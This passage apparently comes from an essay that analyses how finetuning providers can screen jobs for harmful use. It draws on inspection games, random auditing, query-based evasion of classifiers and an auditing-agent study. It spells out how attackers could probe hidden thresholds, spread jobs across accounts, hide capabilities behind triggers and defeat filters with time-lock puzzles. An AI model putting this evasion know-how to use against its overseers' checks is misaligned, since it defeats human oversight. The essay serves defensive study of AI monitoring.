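Test prompts come closer to being a key. Suppose a provider writes 10,000 prompts and draws 200 at random for each finished model. The draw has about 1,400 bits of entropy, far more than a 128-bit key, and is easy to replace. A customer who sees only which categories failed learns little about the wording. Secrecy matters because an attacker who had the exact prompts could train a model to behave well on those and badly elsewhere.

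But the 1,400 bits measure how hard the prompts are to guess, and an attacker doesn't have to guess them. The prompts have to ask for things that the published categories forbid, so an attacker can write similar ones, and a model that behaves well on those will probably pass the real test too. Drawing fresh prompts also doesn't help against a capability hidden behind a secret trigger, because the provider's 10,000 prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger.

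Changing the tests can also hurt honest customers, whereas a bank's customers don't notice when it changes an encryption key. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer retrained a model on a dataset that had passed before, with the same random seed and settings, and the model failed. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, so the company apparently hadn't intended the change. A deliberate change of prompts or thresholds would affect customers in much the same way.

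### Detectors with a key built in

A provider might try to avoid these problems by building a real key into the detector. Researchers have tried this in network security, where an intrusion detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) cited Kerckhoffs's principle and proposed such a key to stop mimicry, in which an attacker shapes an attack to look like normal traffic. Nobody could tell what would pass as normal without the key.

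Two later analyses show how this can fail. The designers of Anagram, a well-known detector, had suggested processing each packet through a secret random mask. *Randomized anagram revisited* describes how an attacker who could send chosen inputs recovered the mask after a short interaction, which made evasion easier than it would have been without randomisation. In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) examined a detector whose learned model and score both depended on a key. They recovered the key with a small number of queries, provided that the system gave them feedback.

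Both secrets were supposed to work as keys, but attackers could learn from wrong guesses. This is hard to avoid in a detector. A cipher's designers can make its output look like noise, so that a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong key. A detector's verdicts have to depend on how suspicious the input is, and if the key also affects them, they reveal information about it.

In *Keyed randomization with adversarial failure curves and moving target defense* (2025), Bergadano, Gupta and Crispo tested two new keyed methods and a moving-target strategy, in which the defence keeps changing, on two public intrusion datasets. Their methods did better than other randomisation techniques against attackers with partial knowledge of the classifier. Frequent changes should help by limiting how long an attacker's knowledge stays useful. But a finetuning provider that changes its detector often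 will also give honest customers inconsistent verdicts.

### Drawing jobs at random

A provider can avoid this leak by using randomness to decide which jobs to inspect, but not to decide the verdict. A deep inspection might use an AI auditing agent like the one in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, which receives the training data, the original model and the finetuned one, and gives the job a risk score. The paper reports more than 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack that basic dataset moderation misses and five harmless models. A provider that can't afford to audit every job this way can audit a random share of them.

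A provider that selects jobs for inspection at random can announce that it inspects 20% of them and even describe the inspection. It needs to hide only the random draw that decides whether a job is inspected. The draw doesn't depend on the system's design, and the provider makes a new one for every job, so an attacker who learns that one job escaped inspection learns nothing about whether the next one will.

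The draw differs from a cryptographic key in one respect. At a 20% inspection rate, the draw for a single job has only 0.72 bits of entropy, less than a coin toss, and an attacker who always guesses "no inspection" will be right four times out of five. A key protects a message because guessing it is hopeless. Random inspection leaves the attacker with a good chance each time, but no way to improve on the published odds. (The provider can generate the draws from a secret 128-bit number, which is a key in the full sense.)

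Let $p$ be the share of jobs that the provider inspects and $d$ the share of harmful jobs that an inspection detects. The provider catches any one harmful job with probability $pd$ and misses it with probability $1 - pd$. If an attacker submits $n$ harmful jobs, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - pd)^n.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$, the chance is 10% for a single job, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Doubling the inspection rate to 40% raises the chance for ten jobs to 89%.

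Random inspection is weak against an attacker who needs only one success, because the first harmful job gets past it 90% of the time. It works better against someone who needs many attempts, and better still if catching one job leads the provider to recheck the account's earlier jobs. The provider can do this on a closed service because it still holds the models.

The formula assumes that the jobs are independent. A good random number generator makes the draws independent, but not the detections, since an attacker may use the same method every time. Suppose, as an extreme case, that $d = 0.5$ because the inspection always detects half of all methods and never the other half. The chance of catching an attacker who uses one method for ten jobs is then $0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^{10})$, or 45% instead of 65%, and it never exceeds 50% however many jobs follow. A published value of $d$ may also be too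 high if attackers know how the inspection works.

The draw must also stay secret until it is too late to cancel a job. If inspected jobs take noticeably longer, an attacker can tell which ones the provider chose and may be able to cancel them. A provider can prevent this by holding all jobs for the same length of time, or by inspecting the chosen jobs only after releasing their models.

### Announcing the odds

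*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the mathematics of this arrangement to work on arms control in the 1960s. An inspection game has an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who is tempted to break a rule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution among the applications.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why fixed plans don't last in such a game. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee obeys and the inspections are wasted. The inspector then prefers to stop, but once inspections stop, the inspectee prefers to cheat and the inspector wants to start again. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random with particular probabilities.

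Suppose an attacker gains $G$ if a harmful finetuning job gets through and loses $L$ if the provider catches it. If the provider inspects a job with probability $p$ and an inspection catches a harmful job with probability $d$, the job is worth submitting when $(1 - pd)G > pdL$. With $pd = 0.1$, the loss must be more than nine times the gain to deter the attacker. Even if the provider inspected every job, with $d = 0.5$ the loss would still have to exceed the gain.

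The result improves if the inspector can credibly announce the odds of inspection in advance. Building on a 1966 analysis by Michael Maschler, von Stengel finds that the inspectee cheats some of the time when the players choose simultaneously, but obeys for as long as inspections remain if the inspector first commits publicly to the same inspection probability. The inspectee obeys because the inspector could always raise that probability slightly and make cheating unprofitable. Publishing the rate therefore satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle and also deters attackers who might otherwise have hoped for a lower rate. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, apply the same idea to inspections that can raise false alarms, as a finetuning screen can.

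The phrase "as long as inspections remain" matters because in von Stengel's model the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, and the inspectee can count them and cheats at every opportunity once they run out. With one inspection left and $n$ periods to go, the inspector should use it now with probability $1/(n + b)$, where $b$ is the penalty for being caught as a multiple of the gain from cheating. For $b = 1$, this is 9% with ten periods left and 33% with two. The right probability doesn't depend on how many violations have already gone unnoticed, which is helpful for a provider.

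A customer usually can't see when a provider inspects, so a finetuning service is less exposed than the inspector in this model. Still, a provider with a monthly quota is better off not using it up before the month ends. Inspecting each job independently with a 20% probability avoids this problem, though the number of inspections will vary, usually between 175 and 225 out of 1,000 jobs.

Customers must also believe the announced rate. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* (2012) shows how the TSA, the US agency that screens air passengers, could make its random searches verifiable. Each day the agency picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it, a short value that fixes the number without revealing it. Officials then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number to get the day's key. A public formula uses the key and a passenger's name to decide whether to search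 that passenger. Passengers can't predict the decision, but at the end of the day the agency reveals its secret number so that anyone can check that the agency followed the formula. A finetuning service could use job numbers instead of names. It might prefer to reveal its secret number only to an auditor, because an attacker who learned that a harmful job had passed a deep inspection would know that their method worked.

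### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using announced-odds games in August 2007. They didn't have enough officers to watch every road into the airport at all times, so until then a checkpoint would be active one day and inactive the next. Anyone who watched for a week could have worked out the pattern, and attackers may watch for far longer. James Butts, a senior official in charge of the airport's police, put the time at 18 to 36 months in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008).

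*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the replacement, a program called ARMOR. It calculates the best odds for each combination of checkpoints, assuming the attacker may know those odds, and then uses them to draw the day's schedule at random. In one illustration, officers can staff two checkpoints on three roads, two of them valuable and one much less so. The program might cover both valuable roads 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time, so every road always has some chance of being guarded.

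Choosing the odds well made a large difference in the researchers' calculations, where three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule scored better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability. The field evidence is weaker. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues pointed out that without a controlled experiment they couldn't attribute the arrests to the schedule.

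A finetuning provider could likewise inspect some jobs more often than others. ARMOR bases its odds on how much damage an attack on each target would do, so a provider could inspect jobs on its most capable models more often. An attacker could then avoid the extra scrutiny only by settling for a weaker model. Odds based on how suspicious a customer looks are easier to exploit, because an attacker can try to look ordinary. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, concluded for a similar reason that an American system that used secret profiles to pick out airline passengers was less secure than random searches. A provider can still use profiles to add inspections on top of a random minimum that applies to everyone.

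Blaze, who found the flaw in Clipper, argued that the TSA had adopted unpredictable airport screening without analysing the threat, and that terrorists could gain from the scheme even when it caught someone. The inspection games above assume that an attacker loses a lot by being caught. A finetuning attacker may lose only an account, which can be easy to replace. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI warns developers that blocking one of their own users works only if that person can't simply open a new account. An attacker who spreads ten harmful jobs over ten accounts still faces a 65% chance that the provider will catch at least one, but if one is caught, the other nine accounts remain. Identity checks or a waiting period for new accounts would make a lost account harder to replace, and the provider wouldn't have to keep either secret.

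## How quickly accept-or-reject answers reveal a hidden rule

Every accept-or-reject answer reveals something about the hidden rule. An attacker who loses an account over a failed job still has the provider's answer and can use it when submitting the next job from another account. A provider can track this leakage by estimating the most that one answer can reveal, adding that up over all the answers a customer has received, and comparing the total with the size of the secret.

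### One threshold on a score the customer controls

The easiest rule for an attacker to uncover is a threshold on a score that the attacker can set at will. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere on a scale of 100 steps. The attacker submits a job that scores in the middle, learns which half contains the threshold, and repeats this with the remaining half. Seven answers are enough because they can distinguish $2^7 = 128$ possibilities, while six can distinguish only 64.

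A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and only carries that much if both outcomes were equally likely. If the customer expects a rejection with probability $q$, the answer carries an average of $h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ bits, the entropy of the two outcomes. A customer who expects to fail 5% of the time learns about 0.29 bits per job. Honest customers usually expect to pass, so they learn less from each answer than someone who designs jobs to land near the threshold.

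The provider could add noise by deliberately giving wrong answers. If a random tenth of the answers are wrong, each one carries $1 - h(0.1)$, or about 0.53 bits, and the customer needs about 13 answers instead of seven. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how many more the customer needs in order to be confident of the result. To find one position among $n$ with an error probability of at most $\delta$, when a share $p$ of the answers are wrong, takes about

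$$(1-\delta)\frac{\log_2 n}{1-h(p)} + \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

answers. For $n = 100$, $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ this comes to about 18. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long scales, so 18 is an estimate.

Noise therefore only multiplies the number of answers the customer needs, and the multiplier stays small until the screen is nearly useless. With 40% of the answers wrong, the customer would need at least about 229, but the provider would also be accepting four in ten of the jobs it meant to reject. The calculation assumes fresh noise for every answer. If the provider instead always gives the same wrong answer to the same file, resubmitting that file reveals nothing new.

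Real rejection messages reveal more than a yes or no. Microsoft's documented messages name the types of harm, and the customer can tell whether the data or the finished model failed. With four types of harm, there are 15 possible failure messages at each of these two stages. Adding the one way to pass gives 31 outcomes, or at most 4.95 bits. OpenAI's results for 13 categories have $2^{13}$ possible combinations, or up to 13 bits. If a customer could control all 13 scores, seven jobs could in principle locate all 13 thresholds, whereas yes-or-no answers might take 91 jobs. The message Ayala quoted also gave a count of violent lines. In a file of 1,000 lines, a count can add nearly ten bits for each type of harm.

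### Rules that take more answers

Finetuning customers can't set their score directly, because they don't see it. They know what they changed in a file, but not how far or in which direction the change moved the score. A classifier also responds to thousands of features of a text, so there is no single scale to search.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many answers an attacker needs in that situation. Their attacker can get a verdict on any input and starts with one input that the classifier accepts and one that it rejects. A cost function measures how far an input departs from what the attacker wants to send. For a spammer, for example, it rises with every word added to or disguised in the ideal sales pitch. The attacker wants the accepted input that departs least from the ideal. Lowd and Meek call a type of classifier learnable if the number of queries needed to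 find that input grows only polynomially with the number of features (as the square or the cube, say) instead of exponentially.

Their main results concern linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. If the features are continuous, an attacker can get as close as they like to the lowest possible cost with polynomially many queries, by repeating a search like the one above for each feature.

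A rule is much harder to learn when its features are either present or absent, as words are. Even finding out whether a given word can ever change a verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Yet if every change counts equally, an attacker can find an accepted input that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning the rule.

Lowd and Meek also describe a rule that resists this attack. It accepts only two of all possible inputs, and an attacker who knows one can find the other only by guessing, as with a password. But a finetuning service that used such a rule would turn away practically all its customers.

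They tested their method on spam filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. They built two filters with almost 290,000 features each and let the simulated attacker change only words from a list of either 1,000 or 23,000. The median number of queries was between 9,000 and 261,000, depending on the filter and the list, and the longest run took almost 6.5 million. In more than half of the runs, the attacker's solution needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker found no words that mattered, which made up 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

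*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extended the polynomial result to a wider family of classifiers, those for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a region without dents or holes. Its algorithms do not need to reconstruct the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs.

A finetuning provider's classifier is probably a language model and belongs to neither family, so we can't use the theorems to work out how many answers an attacker would need. A more complicated rule could take more queries to uncover than a spam filter did. But Lowd and Meek designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse, and they expected an attacker who knew the field to need far fewer queries. An attacker with a similar public classifier already has much of that knowledge. The spam figures suggest that a real classifier can take a thousand or more times as many queries as a visible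 threshold. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when the classifier's answers are noisy, and whether knowledge of a filter is still useful after retraining.

### How long a hidden test lasts

Providers also hide the prompts they use to test finished models. The danger here is overfitting, in which a model does well on those prompts without being any safer in general. Customers who adjust their data after each failed test can cause this even if they never see a prompt and mean no harm.

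Statisticians know the problem from hidden test data in science and machine learning competitions. If people choose all their models before seeing any result, one hidden test can reliably evaluate a very large number of models. With $n$ randomly drawn test prompts and $k$ models, the chance that any measured failure rate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With 95% confidence, 2,000 prompts keep every error within five percentage points for about 550 models, and 4,000 prompts do so for about 12 million.

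This changes if each model depends on the earlier results. Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018) note in *The Everlasting Database* that if the host returns exact scores, someone can completely overfit the hidden data with a number of questions that grows only in proportion to the size of the data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to keep a hidden test, or holdout, usable for longer. The analyst works on open data and uses the hidden data only for checking. If the hidden result is close to the open one, the host confirms this, which reveals a single bit. The host gives a figure, with noise added, only if the two differ. With $n$ hidden data points, the host can then answer exponentially many questions in $n$, as long as fewer than roughly $n^2$ of them produce a mismatch. A finetuning provider could copy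 this by publishing practice prompts and telling customers only whether the hidden test agreed with the practice test.

Dwork and colleagues' other method in effect tracks how much information the answers have leaked. If the answers so far could have come out in $2^b$ different ways, the chance of a misleading result on the next model is at most $2^b$ times the chance on a fresh test. With 4,000 prompts and a tolerance of five percentage points, the chance on a fresh test is about 4 in a billion. After 20 pass-or-fail answers, the chance is still at most about 0.4%, but after 30 the bound exceeds 100% and no longer provides a guarantee.

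The test prompts last longer if most answers are the expected ones. A thousand answers with at most two rejections have only about 500,000 possible combinations, fewer than 20 unrestricted answers have. A provider could therefore count rejections instead of jobs, and replace the test prompts after a set number of rejections. But a realistic screen rejects more than two jobs in a thousand. With 63 rejections, the number in the invented example of a month's screening, the same method would need about 48,000 prompts. This figure assumes the worst case, in which all the customers share their results and act on them together.

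*Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proved that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can use $n$ hidden data points to accurately answer more than about $n^2$ adaptive questions of arbitrary form. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. For 200 hidden prompts, the limit is 40,000 questions, ignoring constants. Hardt and Ullman had earlier put the limit at about $n^3$, and the new limit matches what Dwork and colleagues had already achieved. In the proof, the attacker uses the answers to reconstruct the hidden data and then asks a question on which that data is misleading. This attack would be hard for a finetuning customer to carry out, because it requires precise control over each question and an accurate numerical answer.

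Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, avoided the limit by not answering every question. They designed a leaderboard for competitions like those on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions repeatedly to improve their score. Their leaderboard reveals a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Its error grows only with $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions, whereas the error of Kaggle's system, which rounds scores slightly, grows with $\sqrt{k}$. When Blum and Hardt attacked both leaderboards in an experiment, Kaggle's quickly became inaccurate, while theirs showed only a small bias. On submissions from a real competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two rankings did not differ significantly.

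The simple version of the Ladder assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* found that the hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, which implies that a participant with ten accounts forces the host to collect about ten times as much.

All of these methods keep a test accurate. They don't hide the threshold from a customer who is looking for it.

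### A list that a key protects

Cryptography does solve the problem for hash-matching against a list of known harmful files. To save memory, the provider can store the list of fingerprints as a Bloom filter, a compact structure that always matches a listed item but occasionally matches an unlisted one. For $n$ items and an error rate of $\varepsilon$, this takes about $n \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. A million fingerprints with an error rate of one in a thousand take up about 1.25 megabytes.

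A Bloom filter's error rate holds for inputs chosen without knowledge of the filter. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) considers an attacker who chooses each input after seeing the previous answers. In its example, a mail system stores approved senders in a Bloom filter. A spammer can send test messages to a personal account, see which ones arrive, and perhaps work out many unapproved addresses that the filter lets through by mistake.

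Naor and Yogev's defence is to scramble every item with a secret key before storing it or looking it up. They use a pseudorandom permutation, which in practice can be a standard cipher such as AES. Even if an attacker chooses the list and then asks a long series of adaptive questions, the chance of naming a new wrongly accepted item stays practically at $\varepsilon$. The only extra memory needed is for the key, which takes 16 bytes if it is 128 bits long. They also proved that any compact filter with this strength requires one-way functions, even if it randomises its answers or changes itself after each question. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) uses their model and describes it as the first major one of its kind.

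The key works because checking whether a file is on the list doesn't depend on its similarity to other files. After scrambling, two nearly identical files have nothing in common, so an answer about one reveals nothing about the other. A classifier has to treat similar files alike, which is why the secret keys in intrusion detectors leaked. The drawback of an exact-match list is that it recognises only what is already on it. Also, anyone who has a particular file can still find out whether it is listed by submitting it.

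### What it costs to slow the probing

A provider that can't stop the leakage can reveal less in each answer, charge more for answers or limit their number. Replacing a report on 13 categories with a single pass or fail reduces the most an answer can reveal from 13 bits to one, but honest customers then have to guess what to fix. A rule like the Ladder's, which reports progress only when it is large, would be less severe, though a customer who had fixed half of the problem might see no change.

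Delaying answers limits how many a customer can use in sequence, but each answer remains just as informative. If the provider answered all jobs together once a week, finding one threshold among 100 steps would take seven weeks at one job a week. A customer in a hurry could instead submit 99 jobs in the first week, one for each boundary between steps, or 18 over two weeks. Honest customers would face the same delay, and Woodworth and colleagues observe that people usually want their results sooner.

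As with random inspection, the delay has to be the same for every job, or its length will also reveal information about the rule. Naor and Yogev give another example in which an attacker learns what a web cache contains by measuring how quickly it responds.

Charging for rejected jobs would make probing more expensive. Microsoft currently doesn't charge for them, so an attacker searching for a threshold there pays only for accepted jobs. Even charging full price may not deter anyone. Stanford HAI reported a price of $0.20 for a ten-example job in 2023. At that price, seven answers cost $1.40 and 9,000 cost $1,800. A $50 penalty per rejection would make a long search expensive, but in the invented month of screening it would also charge customers $2,450 for the 49 harmless jobs that were rejected.

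Woodworth and colleagues designed a pricing scheme that mainly charges people whose questions do damage. Their database keeps two hidden samples and answers questions at a low and falling price as long as the two samples agree. If they disagree, someone has probably adapted their questions to the data, and whoever asked the last question pays for new samples three times as large. The maximum total price of $M$ questions grows with $\log M$ for users who ignore earlier answers and roughly with $\sqrt{M}$ for users who adapt to them. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 therefore doubles the maximum for users who don't adapt and multiplies it by about ten for those who do. The database doesn't need to know who is asking, so users can't avoid charges by opening more accounts. In a finetuning service, though, honest customers also adapt, because they edit rejected files and try again. The price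 also reveals something about the hidden data it depends on, and Woodworth and colleagues account for this in their proofs.

Job limits are easy to apply and already exist. In December 2025, Microsoft allowed 100 training jobs in total per Azure OpenAI resource, with one running at a time and up to 20 waiting. A customer could have 30 such resources per region under one subscription, or 3,000 jobs per region. These limits share out computing capacity and are much too high to protect a threshold, though they would hinder a longer search, such as the ones for spam filters. At one hour per job, 9,000 jobs would take over a year on one resource and 12 or 13 days on 30, and the customer would need resources in three regions. A limit low enough to protect a threshold, such as five jobs a month, would make the service useless for many companies.

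Limits also apply per account, and Woodworth and colleagues consider them nearly impossible to enforce because determined users open false accounts, work in groups or share what they learn. The provider can check identities and link accounts that share a payment method, an address or very similar files, then give each linked group one leakage budget. Identity checks put off some honest customers and require the provider to store sensitive documents. Links can be wrong, for example when several clients of one consultancy upload similar data.

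Changing the rule makes old answers less useful, and the more the new rule can differ from the old one, the more this helps. If the provider can tolerate only ten settings of a threshold, an attacker can find the current one with four answers, so the provider would have to change it before most attackers had received four. A job that passes at the strictest setting also passes at every other, so moving the threshold helps only against jobs that pass at some settings and fail at others. Switching to fresh test prompts is better than moving the threshold, though either change can cause the provider to reject an honest customer's dataset that used to pass.

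### When every rejection risks an account

Suspension directly attacks the supply of accounts. Suppose a provider suspends an account after its first rejected job, and an attacker is looking for one threshold among 100 steps on a score they can control. The attacker still learns from the job that ended the account, so every account buys one rejection. With $q$ jobs and at most $r$ rejections, the answers can come out in

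$$\sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{q}{i}$$

ways, and the attacker needs at least 100. This gives the number of jobs the attacker needs in the worst case.

| Accounts the attacker can lose | Jobs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 or more | 7 |

An attacker with one account has to approach the threshold one step at a time, which takes 99 jobs. A second account reduces this to 14, and with five accounts the suspensions no longer slow the attacker.

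Suspending accounts after one rejection hurts honest customers much more than attackers. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 5%, a customer who submits ten harmless jobs has a 40% chance of losing the account. Suspending only after three rejections lowers that chance to about 1%, but it lets an attacker find the threshold with nine jobs from one account.

Suspending accounts can make a rule expensive to uncover if doing so takes thousands of answers. If an attacker needs 9,000, the low end of the medians for spam filters, and a third of them are rejections, the provider's staff would have 3,000 rejections to review. If one review in five leads to a suspension, the attacker loses about 600 accounts. At $100 for each replacement that passes the identity check, that comes to $60,000. Under the same policy, an attacker looking for the single threshold would lose less than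 one account on average. In the invented month, the provider would have to review 63 rejections, 49 of them harmless. If its reviewers could not tell attackers from honest customers, and each harmless rejection came from a different customer, they would wrongly suspend about ten honest customers.

Suspending accounts can therefore protect a complicated classifier, especially if accounts are hard to replace. But almost no policy that honest customers would accept can protect a threshold on a visible score, so a provider should choose its thresholds assuming that attackers already know them.

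## How detectors fare when the attacker knows them

A provider that assumes attackers know its thresholds should also ask what its screen would catch if they knew the whole design. A good cipher stays secure in that case, because attackers still face a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Harm detectors have no such protection, so the only way to learn how well one holds up is to have attackers who know its design try to evade it. Researchers have published several detectors for harmful finetuning since 2025, but they have rarely tested them this way.

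### Why no hard problem protects a detector

The argument has five steps:

1. A cipher gives its owner an advantage that survives publication, the key.
2. A detector gives its owner no such advantage. It computes a score from a job, and anyone who has the detector can compute the same score.
3. Some harmful jobs score below the threshold, because a threshold strict enough to catch them all would turn away too many honest customers.
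4. An attacker needs only one job that passes, and many different jobs would serve the same purpose.
5. Nothing we know of makes such a job hard to find. Unlike wrong guesses at a key, failed attempts show the attacker whether a change helped.

An attacker who has the detector can search privately for a harmful finetuning job that passes it, and no known theorem sets a minimum on how long this takes.

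The search might still take very long. Step 5 is the weakest, because a search can be hard even when nobody knows a reason why it should be. Ciphers also rest on problems that nobody has proved hard, but cryptographers have been attacking the same few problems for decades, while a provider's classifier may be a few months old. A change that lowers a finetuning job's score may also ruin the job, and the attacker has to train a model to find out. Only experiments can show how much this slows an attacker down.

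Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, showed that defences which judge training examples or replies one at a time are fundamentally limited in their ability to prevent finetuning attacks. This limit comes from judging each item separately, so keeping the rule secret does not remove it. To get around it, a provider has to look at many items together, or at the finished model.

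### A theorem that favours the attacker

Cryptographic hardness can even work against a screen. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about filters that read a user's prompt before passing it to a language model. The theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts that can produce a great many different ones. For each such source, there exist a model and an adversarial source of prompts that runs about as fast as the innocent one. The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent prompts.

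The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve. The best-known kind, which Ronald Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996, asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. A solver who doesn't know the primes apparently has to square $r$ and its successive results $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help. The maker knows the primes, so they can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. If $n$ is 2,048 bits long, the maker then needs only a few thousand multiplications, even when $t$ is a billion. In the theorem, the model has enough time to solve the puzzle and the faster filter doesn't, so the filter cannot see what the puzzle conceals.

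Quantum computers would break time-lock puzzles based on squaring, but newer puzzles use a different problem that may withstand them. Finetuning services also meet the requirement for many innocent prompts, since their customers send an enormous variety.

The assumption about speed is more open to question. Ball and colleagues defend it by pointing out that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model redundant, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe. A provider that checks millions of prompts a day needs a fast filter, but one that inspects a finetuning job once, before releasing the model, can use far more computing for the inspection than the model uses for a reply.

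The largest gap between the theorem and practice is that the proof constructs a model that behaves in a contrived way. This shows that a model with this weakness exists, but it doesn't show that any model on the market has it. Ball and colleagues accept this, but reply that flaws that looked artificial in cryptography have often turned up later in real systems. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, which exploited a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity.

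Two further theorems drop the limit on the filter's speed and hold against any polynomial-time filter. Both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, through either a shared key or the model's public key. This assumption is strange for an ordinary chatbot, but less so for a model that the attacker has trained. Another theorem covers filters that read the model's output, including filters slower than the model, but it requires a contrived standard of harm as well as a contrived model.

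These results all concern prompts and outputs, not training data. They give reason to doubt the monitoring of a finetuned model in use, but leave open whether a provider can detect a harmful training file. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety, particularly if they can only send it prompts and read its replies. The provider of a closed model isn't limited to this, because it has the weights and can examine the model's internals.

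### An auditing agent with a public design

The auditing agent mentioned earlier examines whole finetuning jobs but doesn't look inside the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built it by giving tools to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent can read the training data, question the model before and after finetuning, write code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt the benchmark to anything suspicious in the data, which helps it detect models that misbehave only under particular conditions. It scores risk from 0 to 10, and the paper's main result uses a threshold of 9. Egler and colleagues published their prompts, which they kept general so that the agent wouldn't depend on knowing particular attacks.

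The agent audited each of the eight harmful and five harmless models 20 times with each set of tools, which made 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless models per set. With all its tools, the agent flagged the model in 90 of the harmful-model audits, a detection rate of 56.2%, and in one of the harmless-model audits, a false positive rate of 1%.

The detection rate depends on that one audit. To get rid of the false alarm, a provider would have to raise the threshold from 9 to 10, and the detection rate would fall to 6.2% because only ten of the harmful audits scored that high. Other sets of tools gave equally unstable results.

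| Tools the agent could use | Detection rate with no false positives | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus adapted benchmark and summaries of the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these, plus code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a 5% false positive rate, the last three rows have almost the same detection rate. At 1%, detection rates range from 4% to 56%, because they depend on how high the agent happened to score one or two harmless audits. The 56.2% is the best result among nine sets of tools at a 1% false positive rate, and Egler and colleagues chose the threshold using the same audits they report, so the agent could easily do worse on new jobs.

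If the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4% for the true rate. But the audits were 20 repeats on each of only five models, so the real uncertainty is larger. Those five models cannot represent everything that honest customers do, although some were hard cases, including one finetuned on a dataset in Kashmiri and one on insecure code written for teaching.

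Harmful jobs are probably rare, which makes the false positive rate even more important. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are harmful. At the reported rates, the agent flags about 6 of the harmful jobs and 100 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 19 is real. There would be about 540 false alarms if the true false positive rate were 5.4%, and two or three if it were 0.03%. A provider could not reasonably reject customers automatically on this evidence, but its staff could review the 106 or so flagged jobs far more easily than all 10,000.

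An audit with the two basic tools in the table's first row took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the finetuning, so a provider can afford to repeat it. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each job and gave their reports to an eleventh, which investigated further before giving a score. With the same tools, this raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single agent may fixate on one odd example, and the eleventh can check whether the others agree.

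Some of the false alarms were reasonable, because harmless finetuning can weaken a model's refusals and a thorough auditor will notice. The model trained on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were neither coherent nor useful. Flagging it was an error only if the provider wants to catch harmful customers rather than unsafe models.

The auditing agent's design is public, but its 56.2% detection rate was measured against attackers who hadn't read about it, so the figure is limited evidence of how well it would detect informed ones. All eight attacks came from earlier work and weren't developed with this agent in mind. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent themselves and failed, but they warned that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

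### Looking inside the model

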